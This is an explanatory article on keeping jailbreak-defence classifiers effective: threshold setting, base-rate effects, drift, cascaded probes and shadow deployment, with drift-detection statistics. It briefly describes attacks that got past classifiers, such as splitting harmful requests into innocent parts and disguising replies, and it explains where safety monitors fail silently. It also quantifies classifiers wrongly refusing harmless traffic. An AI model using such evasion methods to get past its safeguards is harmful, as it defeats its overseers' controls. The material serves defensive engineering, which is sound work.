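# Keeping jailbreak defences effective as attacks change: monitoring, thresholds and repeated testing

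## Jailbreak defences and why they lose effect

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model to give help its developer intends it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon or working malware. Some jailbreaks work for only one question, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful questions in a domain. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the defences around its Claude models, ranks universal jailbreaks as the greatest risk of real-world harm. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) divide a malicious prompt into an exploit, the wording that gets past the safeguards, and a payload, the harmful question itself. An exploit that works with any payload is worth sharing, and people do share them. In 2023, one website ranked jailbreaks by its users' votes.

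Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its built-in refusals often lag months behind the newest jailbreaks. Developers therefore add safeguard classifiers. A safeguard classifier is a separate model, or a small detector on the protected model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to each word), that scores the harmfulness of each exchange, meaning the user's prompt together with the model's reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system, which cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% by Anthropic's own measurement. That result applies only to the attacks, traffic and model of the time.

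### From score to decision

The simplest detector on activations is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

s = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w the weights and b the constant. Training on labelled examples picks the weights so that harmful exchanges get high values of s. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) average the score over consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) when they train such probes, because otherwise one token with an unusually high score could mark a whole exchange as harmful. A classifier that is a separate language model processes the text instead and returns a probability of harm. The operator compares the score or probability with a threshold. If it is above the threshold, the system blocks the exchange or passes it to a second check that uses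 more compute.

Operators commonly choose the threshold using only harmless traffic, with no attacks in the sample. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, express the threshold as a quantile, the score that a share α of sampled harmless prompts exceeds, where α is the false-alarm budget. If α is 0.1%, one in a thousand of those prompts scores above the threshold.

The false refusal rate is the share of harmless exchanges that the system blocks, and the miss rate is the share of harmful ones that it lets through. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. Anthropic's first system raised the false refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which Cunningham and colleagues give as one reason it was hard to deploy.

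A hypothetical service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are attacks and the rest are harmless. It scores each exchange and refuses those that score above a threshold. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless exchanges and 4 for attacks. With the threshold at 3.09, the service catches about 82 attacks a day and wrongly refuses about 10,000 harmless exchanges. Lowering the threshold to 2.33 would catch about 95 attacks but wrongly refuse about 99,000 harmless exchanges. Raising it to 3.72 would reduce wrongful refusals to about 1,000 but catch only about 61 attacks.

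At 3.09, then, under 1% of the blocked exchanges are attacks. In general, with π for the share of all exchanges that are harmful, d for the share of attacks caught and f for the false refusal rate,

share of blocks that are attacks = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

which here gives 0.0000082 / 0.0010082, or 0.8%. The classifier is not to blame. A randomly chosen attack outscores a randomly chosen harmless exchange 99.8% of the time in this example. (That probability is the AUROC, the usual summary of how well a detector ranks.) Attacks are simply rare, 1 in 100,000, and even a tiny error rate on everything else swamps them. Overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy, and *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, reports precision at a realistic base rate to guard against it.

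Measurements on real detectors give similar results. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases are attacks. If 0.1% were attacks, 0.4% of its alerts would be correct. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when 0.1% of content breaks a rule (100 times the attack rate on the invented service), a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false.

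### Three causes of lost effect

An operator who sets a fixed threshold assumes that future exchanges will score like current ones. This assumption fails when attackers adapt, ordinary traffic changes, or someone replaces the protected model or the classifier. Changes in the attacks or the traffic are called drift. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which covers misuse detectors for Google's models, concludes that robustness to such shifts remains difficult for both probes and language-model classifiers.

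The table shows expected daily values for the invented service after one modest change of each kind, with the threshold left at 3.09.

| Change | False refusals | Attacks caught, of 100 | All blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,008 | 82 | 10,090 |
| Attackers adapt: mean attack score falls from 4 to 3 | 10,008 | 46 | 10,054 |
| Ordinary traffic changes: mean harmless score rises from 0 to 0.3 | 26,354 | 82 | 26,436 |
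| Protected model replaced: every score falls by 0.5 | 1,653 | 66 | 1,719 |

**Attackers adapt.** In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes methods in response to the defence. Testers who went back to Anthropic's first classifiers found two families of attack that got past them. One split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, and the other disguised the model's answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier reading only the answer. Such attacks can also make the model's answers less accurate. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Cunningham and colleagues saw the protected model's accuracy fall from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another, and they expect attackers to find versions that reduce accuracy less. A detector can also become less effective when nobody is targeting it. In Piet and colleagues' data, a fixed detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to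 5.5% in nine months, and they assumed attackers who were not trying to beat it. This kind of loss is hard to see from inside the service because the number of blocks barely changes. In the table, misses triple while blocks fall by 36 in ten thousand.

**Ordinary traffic changes.** New users arrive, or old users find new uses, and harmless exchanges start to score differently. To measure how much the choice of harmless prompts matters, Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on a curated collection of instructions, then ran the detectors on prompts from real chatbot users. One detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts, depending on which of four models it was applied to. Because the study compared two fixed collections rather than following one service over time, it shows how far off a threshold can be but not how quickly it gets there. This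 is the change that operators can see from inside the service, because the flag rate (the share of all traffic that the system blocks) moves and people complain. On the invented service, a small shift in harmless scores adds 16,000 blocks, and attacks would have to grow about two-hundredfold to add as many. Operators may still misread a rising flag rate as a wave of attacks.

**The model or the classifier is replaced.** A probe reads one model's activations, and the successor's activations differ. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) froze probes and their thresholds, which were set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with its public successor and scored the same prompts again. In one update, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another, detection of harmful prompts fell from 73.8% to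 36.5%, and the probe also flagged far fewer harmless prompts. The AUROC hardly changed in either case.

In Shire and Kim's 18 tests, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and at least halved in one. Those figures overstate the danger for a typical chat service, because nine of those eleven updates started from a base model, which has had no training to follow instructions. The rate changed that much in two of the eight updates between instruction-trained models. They caution that their two batches of tests also differed in data and input format, so the kind of update may not explain the difference in results.

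Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report a much worse result in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. When they added about 2% artificial noise to the inputs of a toxicity classifier, its AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than chance. They caution in an appendix that real updates may behave differently, and in Shire and Kim's main tests of real updates, no AUROC changed by more than 0.0058. An update is more likely to leave the threshold in the wrong place than to stop the classifier from ranking exchanges well.

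A classifier that reads only text does not have this fault, although it has not seen the new model's replies before. Replacing the classifier has the same effect as replacing the model under a probe, because the new version's scores may not be on the same scale as the old version's. In all these cases, the sign of a problem is a sudden step up or down in the scores on the date of the change.

### Why the loss is silent

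A user who is wrongly refused may complain or try again, but an attacker who got the help they wanted will do neither, and the log of their exchange looks like any other that passed. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, gives the example of a classifier whose accuracy has slipped from 95% to 80%. The drop produces no error signal until somebody supplies correct labels, which seldom happens in real time in production, and a periodic check may find the problem only after days or weeks.

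In the invented service, the ordinary figures are of little help. When attackers adapt, the daily number of blocks drops by 36, but chance alone moves that number by about 100 from one day to the next. The figures are in a way more misleading when the model is replaced, because refusals fall by more than four fifths and complaints presumably fall too. Anyone watching the refusal count would think the update was an improvement, even though missed attacks rise from 18 a day to 34.

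Checking a classifier's accuracy requires labels, because its confidence can stay high when accuracy falls. In Sahoo and colleagues' simulation, mean confidence fell by only 14% while accuracy dropped to about half, and the classifier gave 72% of its wrong answers with high confidence. Monitors can also fail for simpler reasons. Leong tested reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before answering, as monitors with a 16-token limit. Three of them used up the limit before reaching a verdict and returned no valid score in 100 attempts. Software that treats an empty answer as a default score would have continued as if the monitor were working.

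### What a small count can tell

Finding misses therefore takes labels or deliberate testing, and both yield small counts. If events occur independently and at a steady rate, the count in a given period follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected count. This gives the figure of 100 for 10,000 blocks, which is 1% of the total. An expected count of 4 has a standard deviation of 2, which is 50% of the expected count.

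The exact 95% interval for an observed count k runs from the expected count at which k or more events would occur 2.5% of the time to the expected count at which k or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. For k = 2, the interval is 0.24 to 7.2, so the upper limit is about 30 times the lower.

The number of vulnerabilities found in the red-team tests of Cunningham and colleagues does not, on its own, establish that the newer system they tested is stronger than the older one. (Red-teaming is an organised attempt by testers to break a defence.) They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight harmful questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older system and 2 in 226,000 against the newer one, or 0.019 and 0.009 per thousand queries. The intervals around those rates are 0.010 to 0.032 and 0.001 to 0.032, and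 they should be wider, because one tester sends many related queries and the events are therefore not independent. If the two systems were equally weak, a split at least this favourable to the newer one would still occur about a quarter of the time. The improvement may well be real, since the time testers needed also favours the newer system. The one attack that got answers to all eight questions on it took 100 hours to find, against an average of 27 hours for the four that did so on the older system.

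If n independent trials produce no events, the upper 95% limit on the event's rate is about 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. The limit is the rate p at which the chance of seeing no events, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact limit, 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence, and warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because a small trial had no adverse events.

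Suppose a reviewer at the invented service reads 300 randomly chosen exchanges that the classifier passed and finds no attack. Under the rule, attacks could still make up as much as 1% of passed exchanges, which on this traffic would be 100,000 missed attacks a day. The true number is 18 a day. To lower the limit to that number, the reviewer would have to read about 1.7 million randomly chosen exchanges and find no attack.

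The rule of three also assumes that the trials would have revealed the event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to check how thorough the search was whenever a study reports no events. In the bounty programme for a later version of Anthropic's system, 569,000 queries produced no jailbreak that answered all eight questions in nearly full detail. By the rule of three, that puts the upper limit on the rate at about 5 per million queries. Expert testers outside the programme still found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort. The limit applied to the kind of queries the programme's participants sent, and the experts sent different ones.

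### The maintenance cycle

A jailbreak defence needs regular maintenance to stay effective. The operator sets a threshold and records how the classifier behaves on fixed test sets and on traffic, as a baseline for later measurements. The operator then monitors live scores for shifts, has samples of traffic labelled to estimate how many attacks get through, and repeats the same red-team tests at intervals. The findings are used to retrain the classifier, which can be done on a schedule if drift is slow but must happen sooner if a new jailbreak is spreading. Retraining the classifier or replacing the protected model may shift the scores, and the operator then needs to reset the threshold. If missed attacks or refusals still exceed what the service can accept, the operator has to restrict the model or find another defence.

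## Setting the first threshold and recording a baseline

To set the first threshold, an operator chooses a false refusal rate that the service can tolerate, scores a sample of harmless exchanges, and sets the threshold so that only this share of the sample scores above it. They then measure how many attacks score below the threshold, using attacks that were not used to train the classifier. If too many do, the operator has to tolerate more false refusals or find a better classifier.

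At 0.1%, a user who sends 20 harmless messages a day would meet a wrongful refusal about once in 50 days if refusals fell evenly. They don't. The chemical-weapons classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* added 0.38 percentage points to refusals in ordinary conversations but flagged 26% of a set of graduate-level chemistry questions. Anthropic's researchers therefore worked with several limits at once. They tried combinations of thresholds for the prompt classifier and the reply classifier, and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits:

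- at most 0.5 points of added false refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT logs
- at most 5% false refusals on single-turn WildChat prompts
- at most 5 points of added false refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful

Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* instead picks the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic and 5 for missed attacks. On the invented service of the previous section (10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them attacks), those weights would put the threshold at 2.58, and the service would refuse 50,000 harmless exchanges a day and catch 92 attacks. One missed attack would count as much as 10,000 wrongful refusals, despite the larger weight on false alarms, because the weights apply to rates and harmless exchanges outnumber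 attacks 100,000 to 1. Setting the threshold by a quantile makes the number of refusals explicit but leaves unstated how many refusals one missed attack is worth.

### How many harmless exchanges to score

With a target false refusal rate of 0.1%, only 10 of 10,000 sampled harmless exchanges score above the threshold, and a count that small can vary a lot by chance. The exact 95% confidence interval for the count is 4.8 to 18.4, so the true false refusal rate could be from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The table shows what this means for the invented service.

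| Harmless exchanges scored | Scores above the threshold | True false refusal rate (95% interval) | False refusals a day | Attacks caught, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% | 4,800 to 18,400 | 76 to 86 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% | 8,100 to 12,200 | 80 to 83 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.094% to 0.106% | 9,400 to 10,600 | 81 to 82 |

The precision of the estimated rate depends on the number of scores above the threshold rather than the total sample size. Tehabsim and colleagues set a 5% threshold on 200 prompts, which leaves 10 scores above it, so they treated a rate of up to about 9% on new prompts as possibly due to chance. Estimating the rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 400 scores above the threshold, or 400,000 exchanges at a 0.1% target.

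Formal guarantees can be much weaker than this. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a bound that holds for any distribution of scores. With m independent harmless exchanges and a target q, the true rate is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

q + √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

For 10,000 exchanges and 95% confidence, the square root is 1.36 percentage points, so a target of 0.1% guarantees only that the true rate is at most 1.46%. Reducing the margin to 0.02 points would take 46 million exchanges. The bound is loose because it covers every possible threshold at once and doesn't account for how rarely harmless exchanges score this high. The bound is adequate for a target of 5%.

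Both calculations assume that exchanges are independent. *SearchInject* (2026), a study of a filter for manipulated search results, shows how this assumption can fail. In calibration, the filter's threshold wrongly removed 0.498% of clean results, just inside a limit of 0.5%, but a document that came up for several queries counted several times. Chat traffic has the same problem when one customer's software sends thousands of near-identical prompts. If two customers account for all ten of the scores above the threshold, the uncertainty is much larger than the table shows. An operator can allow for this by resampling whole accounts, rather than single exchanges, when computing the interval.

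### Which harmless exchanges to score

A larger sample doesn't help if its traffic differs from the traffic the defence will monitor. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a detection rule raised no false alerts on 192 harmless replies from each of two models. By the rule of three, the true rate on such replies should be below about 1.6%. When the requests used new templates and included material in new formats, the same rule flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's.

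A threshold set on one public collection of chatbot conversations can flag a substantially different share of prompts in another. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 WildChat prompts. Given sampling error, the true rate on WildChat could be roughly 0.8% to 1.2%. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts filtered in the same way. One visible difference between the samples is language, with 46% of the WildChat prompts in English compared with 79% of the LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds carried over better between two sets of real users' prompts than from curated instructions to either set, but never exactly.

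The best sample is therefore the service's own traffic, but it contains attacks. At 1 attack in 100,000 exchanges, this hardly matters. If 1 in 1,000 were an attack, a threshold set to flag 0.1% of all exchanges on the invented service would be 3.44 instead of 3.09, and the share of attacks caught would drop from 82% to 71%. Only the highest scores determine the threshold, so with a sample of 100,000 exchanges, a reviewer can read the few hundred highest-scoring ones, remove the attacks and recompute the quantile.

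### Measuring misses on attacks kept out of training

"Kept out of training" can mean several things. Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had not been used in training. That guards against a classifier that has learned one person's habits, but a new red-teamer may use a trick that is already in the training data. *Constitutional Classifiers* held out techniques instead, with 5,681 attempts built from methods and text transformations that had not been used to generate training data. This is closer to what the operator will face when a new jailbreak appears.

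Developers should not tune the system on the same attacks they use to measure its misses. Cunningham and colleagues used one test set both to choose the best weighting for each pair of classifiers and to report the pair's attack success rate, so the reported rates are somewhat too low. The effect is probably slight for the pairing of a probe with a separate classifier, because equal weights did almost as well.

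An average miss rate can hide a family of attacks that gets through almost every time. Tehabsim and colleagues describe a detector that ranked attacks from one family above harmless prompts 94% of the time, yet caught only 11% of them at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts. When they lowered the threshold so that it flagged 7.6% of harmless prompts, the detector caught every attack in the family, because the family's scores were clustered just below the original threshold. When scores cluster like this, sampling error in the threshold can determine whether the defence stops the whole family or none of it, so it is worth measuring each family's miss rate at both ends of the threshold's plausible range.

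The test should run on the deployed system, because a test that only compares scores with a threshold would miss harmful text that reaches the user before the reply is stopped. When a classifier reads the reply as the model writes it, even a correct block comes after the user has seen the beginning. In one check in *Constitutional Classifiers*, 1.17% of attack attempts had already yielded harmful content when the classifier blocked them. During the prototype's bounty programme, a software error also let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

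### A detailed case: Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, from January 2026, has two stages. A linear probe on the protected model's activations scores every exchange as the model writes its reply. If the score exceeds a threshold, a second classifier, which is a language model, reads the prompt and reply together.

The probe has to judge replies that are still in progress, although its training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange often begins innocently, and ordinary training would push the probe to treat such beginnings as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues deal with this in two steps. They average the probe's score over the latest 16 tokens, and then weight each position's contribution to the training error by how harmful it looks to the probe:

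weight at position t = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score at position t and the sum runs over all positions in the exchange. A position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The innocent beginning of a harmful exchange thus adds almost nothing to the error, while a confident alarm in a harmless exchange adds a great deal. That is the right emphasis for a system in which a single alarm can cut off the reply. In operation, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token average, because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

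Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the protected model has already produced. By the paper's estimates for Google's open Gemma models, a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

Anthropic made the second-stage classifier by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. For escalated exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

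z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Both scores are logits, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful. Suppose the probe gives 2 (a probability of 88%) and the classifier gives −3 (5%). The combined score is −0.25 (44%), because the classifier's low score pulls the result below 50% while the probe's high score keeps it well above 5%. Combining the scores helps because the detectors tend to rank attacks differently. On red-team exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other.

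### Why the two stages need different rules

The probe's threshold determines which exchanges go to the second-stage classifier, and the threshold on the combined score determines which ones the system refuses. A false alarm from the probe uses some computation but does not bother the user. If the probe misses an attack, the classifier never receives it, so the cascade can't catch a larger share of attacks than the probe does.

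Setting the first threshold to escalate only 0.1% of harmless traffic would therefore be a mistake. The invented service's cascade could then catch at most 82 of 100 attacks, however good its second stage. If the service instead escalates 5.5% of harmless traffic, the first threshold is 1.60 and 99 of the 100 attacks reach the second stage.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how they set the thresholds in an earlier cascade, in which both stages were language models. They set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming. They set the second using harmless traffic, so that the second-stage classifier alone would flag 0.1% of WildChat. Both stages had to flag an exchange before the cascade refused it, so the cascade could refuse at most 0.1% of WildChat.

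The computation budget limits how much traffic the first stage can escalate. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) notes that escalating k% of exchanges takes k% of the computation needed to run the second-stage monitor on all of them. In Anthropic's earlier cascade, the first-stage model used about a third as much computation per exchange as the second, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second. If running the second stage on all traffic takes 1 unit of computation, that cascade took 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, 77% of it in the first stage. With a probe that uses almost no computation as the first stage and 5.5% of traffic escalated, the total falls to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much.

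Google's cascade applies two thresholds to the probe's score. The system passes exchanges below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only those in between to a language model. This saves computation on the most obvious attacks, but the language model never corrects the probe's most confident errors. Anthropic's design sends even the highest-scoring exchanges to the second stage.

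### Shadow deployment and live flag rates

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic evaluated the new system in shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a shadow deployment, a classifier scores live exchanges and the operator records its decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic. The full system flagged 0.05% of the traffic, or about 1 in 110 of the escalated exchanges.

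At this stage, an operator can correct a badly placed threshold before it affects any user. Sample size is also no longer a problem, because the invented service would collect 100,000 exchanges in under 15 minutes. It should still run the trial for weeks, since people ask different things on a Tuesday morning than on a Sunday night. The trial can't show how attackers will respond, because nothing blocks them yet.

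It also gives a flag rate rather than a false refusal rate, because nobody has labelled the exchanges. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, whereas Cunningham and colleagues define it as a share of all queries. The two rates are close when attacks are rare, as they are on the invented service.

The paper compares four systems, with computing costs relative to a rebuilt version of the previous generation:

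| System | Relative compute cost | Share of production traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation, rebuilt (separate prompt and reply classifiers) | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production system (probe, then probe plus classifier) | 3.5% | 0.050% |

According to an appendix, the flag rates were measured in the first week after each system's deployment. Those weeks differed between systems, so some of the variation in the rates may come from differences in traffic.

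Anthropic had calibrated the first two systems in the table to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On live traffic, one flagged 0.073% and the other 0.038%, an almost twofold difference despite the same calibration. The cascade of two language models flagged 0.036%, partly because its first stage can only reduce the number of refusals. All three flagged less than their target, whereas the monitors in the studies of public data mostly flagged more than theirs. Calibrating on a public corpus therefore doesn't reliably show whether a monitor will flag more or less than its target.

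Flagging too little lets more attacks through. If the invented service could tolerate 0.1% but ran at 0.036%, its threshold would be 3.38 and it would catch 73 attacks a day instead of 82. A public corpus is good enough for a provisional threshold, which the operator can then correct using shadow traffic.

The size of the often-quoted drop in refusals depends heavily on which early system is used as the baseline. Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The 0.38% is a net increase of about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it comes from the January 2025 system, whose classifiers covered only chemical weapons. The same paper gives a rate of about 44% for the prototype that red-teamers attacked, and about 1.74% for an improved version with a different set of rules.

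The production system flagged 0.050% of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% flagged by the rebuilt last-generation system, but more than either of the two systems that came between them. It clearly improved on computation, using an eighth as much as the cascade before it, and red-teamers found fewer serious vulnerabilities per query in it than in the others.

### The baseline record

Every later check compares the system with its state at launch, so the operator has to record that state in enough detail to repeat the measurements.

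| Part of the record | What to store |
|---|---|
| Versions | Protected model; probe weights, layers and averaging method; second-stage classifier and its instructions; weights for combining scores; both thresholds; software release |
| Calibration sample | Source, dates, filters and languages; numbers of exchanges and accounts; number of scores above the threshold |
| Score distributions | The median and the scores that 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of exchanges exceed, for each stage and for the combined score, with harmless traffic and test attacks kept apart |
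| Flag rates by type of traffic | Counts of exchanges seen, escalated and blocked, by product, language, topic and length |
| Test sets | A fixed set of attacks sorted by family and a fixed set of harmless prompts, including difficult ones, with the score of every item |
| Grader | The person or model that judges whether a reply was harmful, its instructions and pass mark, and a sample of its verdicts that people have checked |

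A threshold alone is not enough to rebuild a system. *SearchInject* reports its filter's threshold to six decimal places, but notes that rerunning the filter also requires the trained parameters. In a cascade, each stage needs its own score record. If a new protected model lowered every probe score by 1, the combined score of an escalated exchange would fall by 0.55, but the combined score alone would not show which stage's scores had changed.

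The baseline should record attacks and harmless traffic separately because harmless traffic dominates any combined average. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. It measured calibration error, the gap between a detector's confidence and how often it is right. Across six tests with indirect attacks, the average error was 0.146 for all inputs and 0.915 for the attacks alone.

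The baseline should also divide harmless traffic by type. The probe that Google's researchers selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 1.2% of very long ones and 6.7% of legitimate security questions. If security questions became more common on such a service, the overall flag rate would rise even if the classifier stayed the same, and only a record by type of traffic would show why. The record should include counts as well as percentages, because a rate of 0.05% is hard to interpret without the number of exchanges it is based on.

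Changing the grader can change the miss rate even if the defence stays the same. Tehabsim and colleagues checked by hand 40 replies that an automatic grader had marked as harmful, and only 3 met a stricter standard of usable harm. The pass mark matters as much. In the bounty programme described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, a reply counted as a successful jailbreak if it earned at least half the score of an unrestricted model's answer. In the automated tests, a reply could count if it covered a quarter of the topics in such an answer and passed some further checks.

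## Watching live traffic for signs of degradation

Once an operator has recorded a baseline, they can compare live traffic with it using several measurements that don't need labelled exchanges: how often the system flags or escalates exchanges, how the scores and the activations behind them are distributed, how often two classifiers disagree, and how often a classifier returns no usable score. None of these measures the miss rate directly, so the operator has to infer it from changes in them.

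### Flag and escalation rates

Counting flags and escalations takes no extra work, because the system already makes both decisions. Suppose the invented service runs a cascade whose first stage escalates 5.5% of traffic, or about 548,000 exchanges a day. Random variation in that count is about 740 a day, or 0.1%, compared with 1% for the 10,000 daily blocks. The escalation count is therefore more sensitive to a shift in ordinary scores. Weekly patterns cause much larger changes in both counts, so it makes sense to compare each hour with the same hour a week earlier.

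Comparing the escalation and flag counts can suggest where a change began. If escalations double while flags stay level, the second stage is giving the extra exchanges low scores, and the likely causes are new harmless traffic or a shift in the probe's scores. If flags halve while escalations stay level, the operator should check the second stage first.

Neither count reveals much about missed attacks, which arrive as passed traffic, as Sandoval and Topcu (2026) note in *Regime-Conditional Verification*.

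### The distribution of scores

A flag rate records only whether each score was above the threshold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, a standard measure of the difference between two samples, uses all the scores. A sliding-window KS monitor works as follows:

1. The operator scores a sample of ordinary exchanges and freezes it as the reference. If the reference kept updating, it would absorb slow drift and the monitor would never register it.
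2. The monitor keeps the latest w scores from live traffic in a window, and each new score pushes out the oldest.
3. For every value x, the monitor works out F(x), the share of scores at or below x, in the window and in the reference. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max over x of |F_window(x) − F_reference(x)|

4. If D exceeds a preset level, the monitor raises an alarm.

If 90 of 100 reference scores are at or below 0.1 but only 65 of the latest 100 are, then D is at least 0.25.

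The monitor tests again after every exchange, so it has many chances to raise a false alarm, and the alarm level has to allow for that. For a single comparison of two samples of 100, textbook tables put the 5% level at about 0.19. Leong instead sets the level by simulation, running the monitor on 50 streams of only ordinary prompts, recording the highest D in each, and taking the 97th percentile of those 50 maxima. In one test with a window and a reference of 100 scores each, this gave a level of 0.292. Increasing the reference to 500 scores lowered the level to 0.187, because a larger reference is less noisy.

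Leong's study is a single-author preprint from June 2026, since revised. It tests two small classifiers (86 million parameters each) and two large ones (Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion, and ShieldGemma, with 9 billion). Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, then switched to 300 prompts of one of five kinds: paraphrased harmful prompts, harmful prompts in Singlish, long texts with a harmful passage inside, real jailbreaks from public collections, or prompts with an automatically optimised ending. Using 20 random seeds and two window sizes for each classifier and kind of prompt gave 800 runs.

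Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the switch and the monitor raised none on a matching stream without a switch. The monitor met this standard in 86.8% of runs. It raised an alarm in every run, but the other 106 runs had an alarm too early, an alarm on the matching stream, or both. The mean delay was 39.7 exchanges with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. The delay varied with the pairing, from 24 exchanges for one of the small classifiers on real jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard on Singlish.

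These conditions made detection easier, because every prompt after the switch was of the new kind. By the time of a typical alarm, about 40% of the window had changed. Leong cautions that the shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference harmless, so the benchmark tests whether a monitor detects a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. For example, the monitor succeeded in 89% of the runs with long texts, even though the test software had cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, leaving only harmless filler in two thirds of the long ones. So the monitor was responding to unfamiliar text, whether or not that text was harmful.

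False alarms are a bigger problem in practice. The share of 500-prompt streams of ordinary traffic that triggered one ranged from 2.0% for one classifier to 9.5% for another. The invented service handles the equivalent of 20,000 such streams a day, so this monitor, restarted for each stream, would raise between 400 and 1,900 false alarms daily. A real operator would monitor a sample of the traffic or use much longer windows, and would calibrate on streams as long as the interval it wants between false alarms. It should also calibrate on more than 50 streams, because the 97th percentile of 50 stream maxima depends almost entirely on the two highest.

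The calibration streams must also resemble real traffic. Leong assembled 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including general chat, code and creative writing, and ran the monitor for one classifier on the mixture. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of creative writing, even though Leong had already removed the creative prompts that the classifier scored as unsafe. When Leong recalibrated the alarm level on a representative sample of the mixture, the rate fell to 2.6%.

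### Betting against the reference

Leong also tested a detector that needs no separately tuned alarm level for each classifier. It treats monitoring as a betting game. Each new score gets a p-value, which is twice the share of reference scores at least as high or twice the share at least as low, whichever is smaller. A score near the middle of the reference has a p-value near 1, and an extreme score has one near 0. The detector starts with one unit of imaginary money and multiplies it after each exchange by

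κ · p^(κ − 1)

where Leong set κ to 0.3. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by 7.5, while one of 0.5 roughly halves it. The break-even point is 0.18.

As long as traffic follows the reference, the p-values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, so the average multiplier is exactly 1 and the game is fair. The money in a fair game is a martingale, so by Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If the alarm level is 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the game lasts. With a KS monitor, the chance of a false alarm keeps growing with time.

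A single bet would shrink to almost nothing during weeks of ordinary traffic and take too long to grow back when something changed. Leong's detector therefore starts a new bet at every exchange and keeps the latest 50 running. It raises the alarm level from 20 to 1,000 to account for the 50 simultaneous bets. With a reference of 500 scores, even the most extreme score multiplies a bet by only about 14, so an alarm requires at least three extreme scores close together.

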